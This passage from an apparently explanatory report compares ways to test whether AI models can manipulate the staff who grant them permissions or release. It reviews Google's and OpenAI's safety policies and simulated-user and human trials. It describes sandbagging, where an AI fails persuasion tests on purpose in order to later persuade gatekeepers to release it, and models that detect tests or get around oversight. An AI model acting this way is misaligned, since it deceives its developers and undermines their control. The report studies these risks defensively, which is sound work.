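Google's policy has a similar gap. It classes manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google DeepMind must judge its safeguards adequate before releasing it to the public, but not before using it inside the company, where gatekeepers work. A separate threshold for models that might undermine human control does trigger checks on risky internal use. Google defines that threshold by a model's awareness of its situation and its ability to get around basic oversight. Persuading an overseer could count, but the definition does not mention persuasion.

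For testing to help, someone must also act when it finds a dangerous ability. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not saying who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

### Why simulated people are a weak substitute

Gausen lists five ways to measure an AI's influence on people, roughly from least to most expensive. She says developers mostly use the first two because they can run them regularly.

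| Test | What testers do | What they could learn about a gatekeeper's risk |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | Ask the model to influence someone and see if it refuses | Whether it will try |
| Simulated user | Have the model talk to another AI that plays a person | Which tactics it uses |
| Red teaming | Have experts try to make the model misbehave | What could go wrong, but not how often |
| Monitoring | Study conversations after release | How it affects the public, once it is too late to hold it back |
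| Randomised trial | Assign people at random to different models or conditions | How often people give way, if the trial resembles the job |

A tester can see that a model has written a good argument, but Gausen points out that the argument's effect depends on who reads it, what they already believe and how long they have been talking to the model. If a simulated gatekeeper gives in, that may reveal more about the AI playing the gatekeeper than about the AI being tested.

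MindGames shows that testing a model on a stand-in for people can be misleading. A developer who had tested o3 only on the rational bot, without showing o3 the bot's views, would have badly underestimated how well o3 did with people.

Simulations can also make a model look more manipulative than it is. Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini used manipulative tactics more often with simulated people than with real ones, probably because the simulated people behaved differently. Counting tactics is a poor measure of success, since using more of them often didn't make Gemini more persuasive.

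Researchers could make simulated people more realistic by training them on data from past trials. But the data would show how people responded to earlier, weaker persuaders, mostly in trials where they had nothing to guard. Developers most need to catch a model that has a new way of persuading people, and the simulation would be least reliable for that model.

A model might also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An AI that planned to persuade its gatekeepers to release it later would have a reason to fail a persuasion test, whether the target was simulated or real. OpenAI says it will look for test methods that overcome sandbagging, or use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

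### Why trials with people are slow

Gausen's team considers randomised trials with people the gold standard, and Google has used them. According to King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google's manipulation tests are based on the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues. Google applied those tests to Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

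Such trials need many participants. Suppose one model persuades 0.5 per cent of gatekeepers and its successor persuades 1 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 gatekeepers for each model. Some effects also take time to appear, however many people take part. Kirk and colleagues needed four weeks of daily conversations to study attachment.

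Developers keep changing their models. OpenAI said in 2025 that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and therefore needed automated tests that could keep up. Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, then decides whether later versions have changed enough to need another. It bases that decision on factors such as the model's size and general benchmark scores, and may also run quick versions of its safety tests.

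Such a check could miss persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4o, and the newer one was more persuasive, though apparently no larger. A developer who ran a human trial on the older version but relied on general benchmarks for the newer one could have missed the change.

The trials most relevant to gatekeepers are also the hardest to justify ethically. Akbulut and colleagues used fictitious funds and supplements because causing participants real harm would be wrong. But a gatekeeper who knows that nothing bad can happen has less reason to refuse. King says Google is looking for an ethical way to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held beliefs.

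A company could get closer to the real situation by testing its own staff. Many firms already send employees fake phishing emails to see who clicks. An AI developer could similarly have a model ask staff for permissions they should refuse, without telling them which requests were tests, and make sure that approval didn't actually give the model those permissions. This would test the gatekeepers' resolve and the company's procedures as well as the model's skill. But few companies have enough gatekeepers to measure a small risk this way, and a model that detected the test might not show its full ability.
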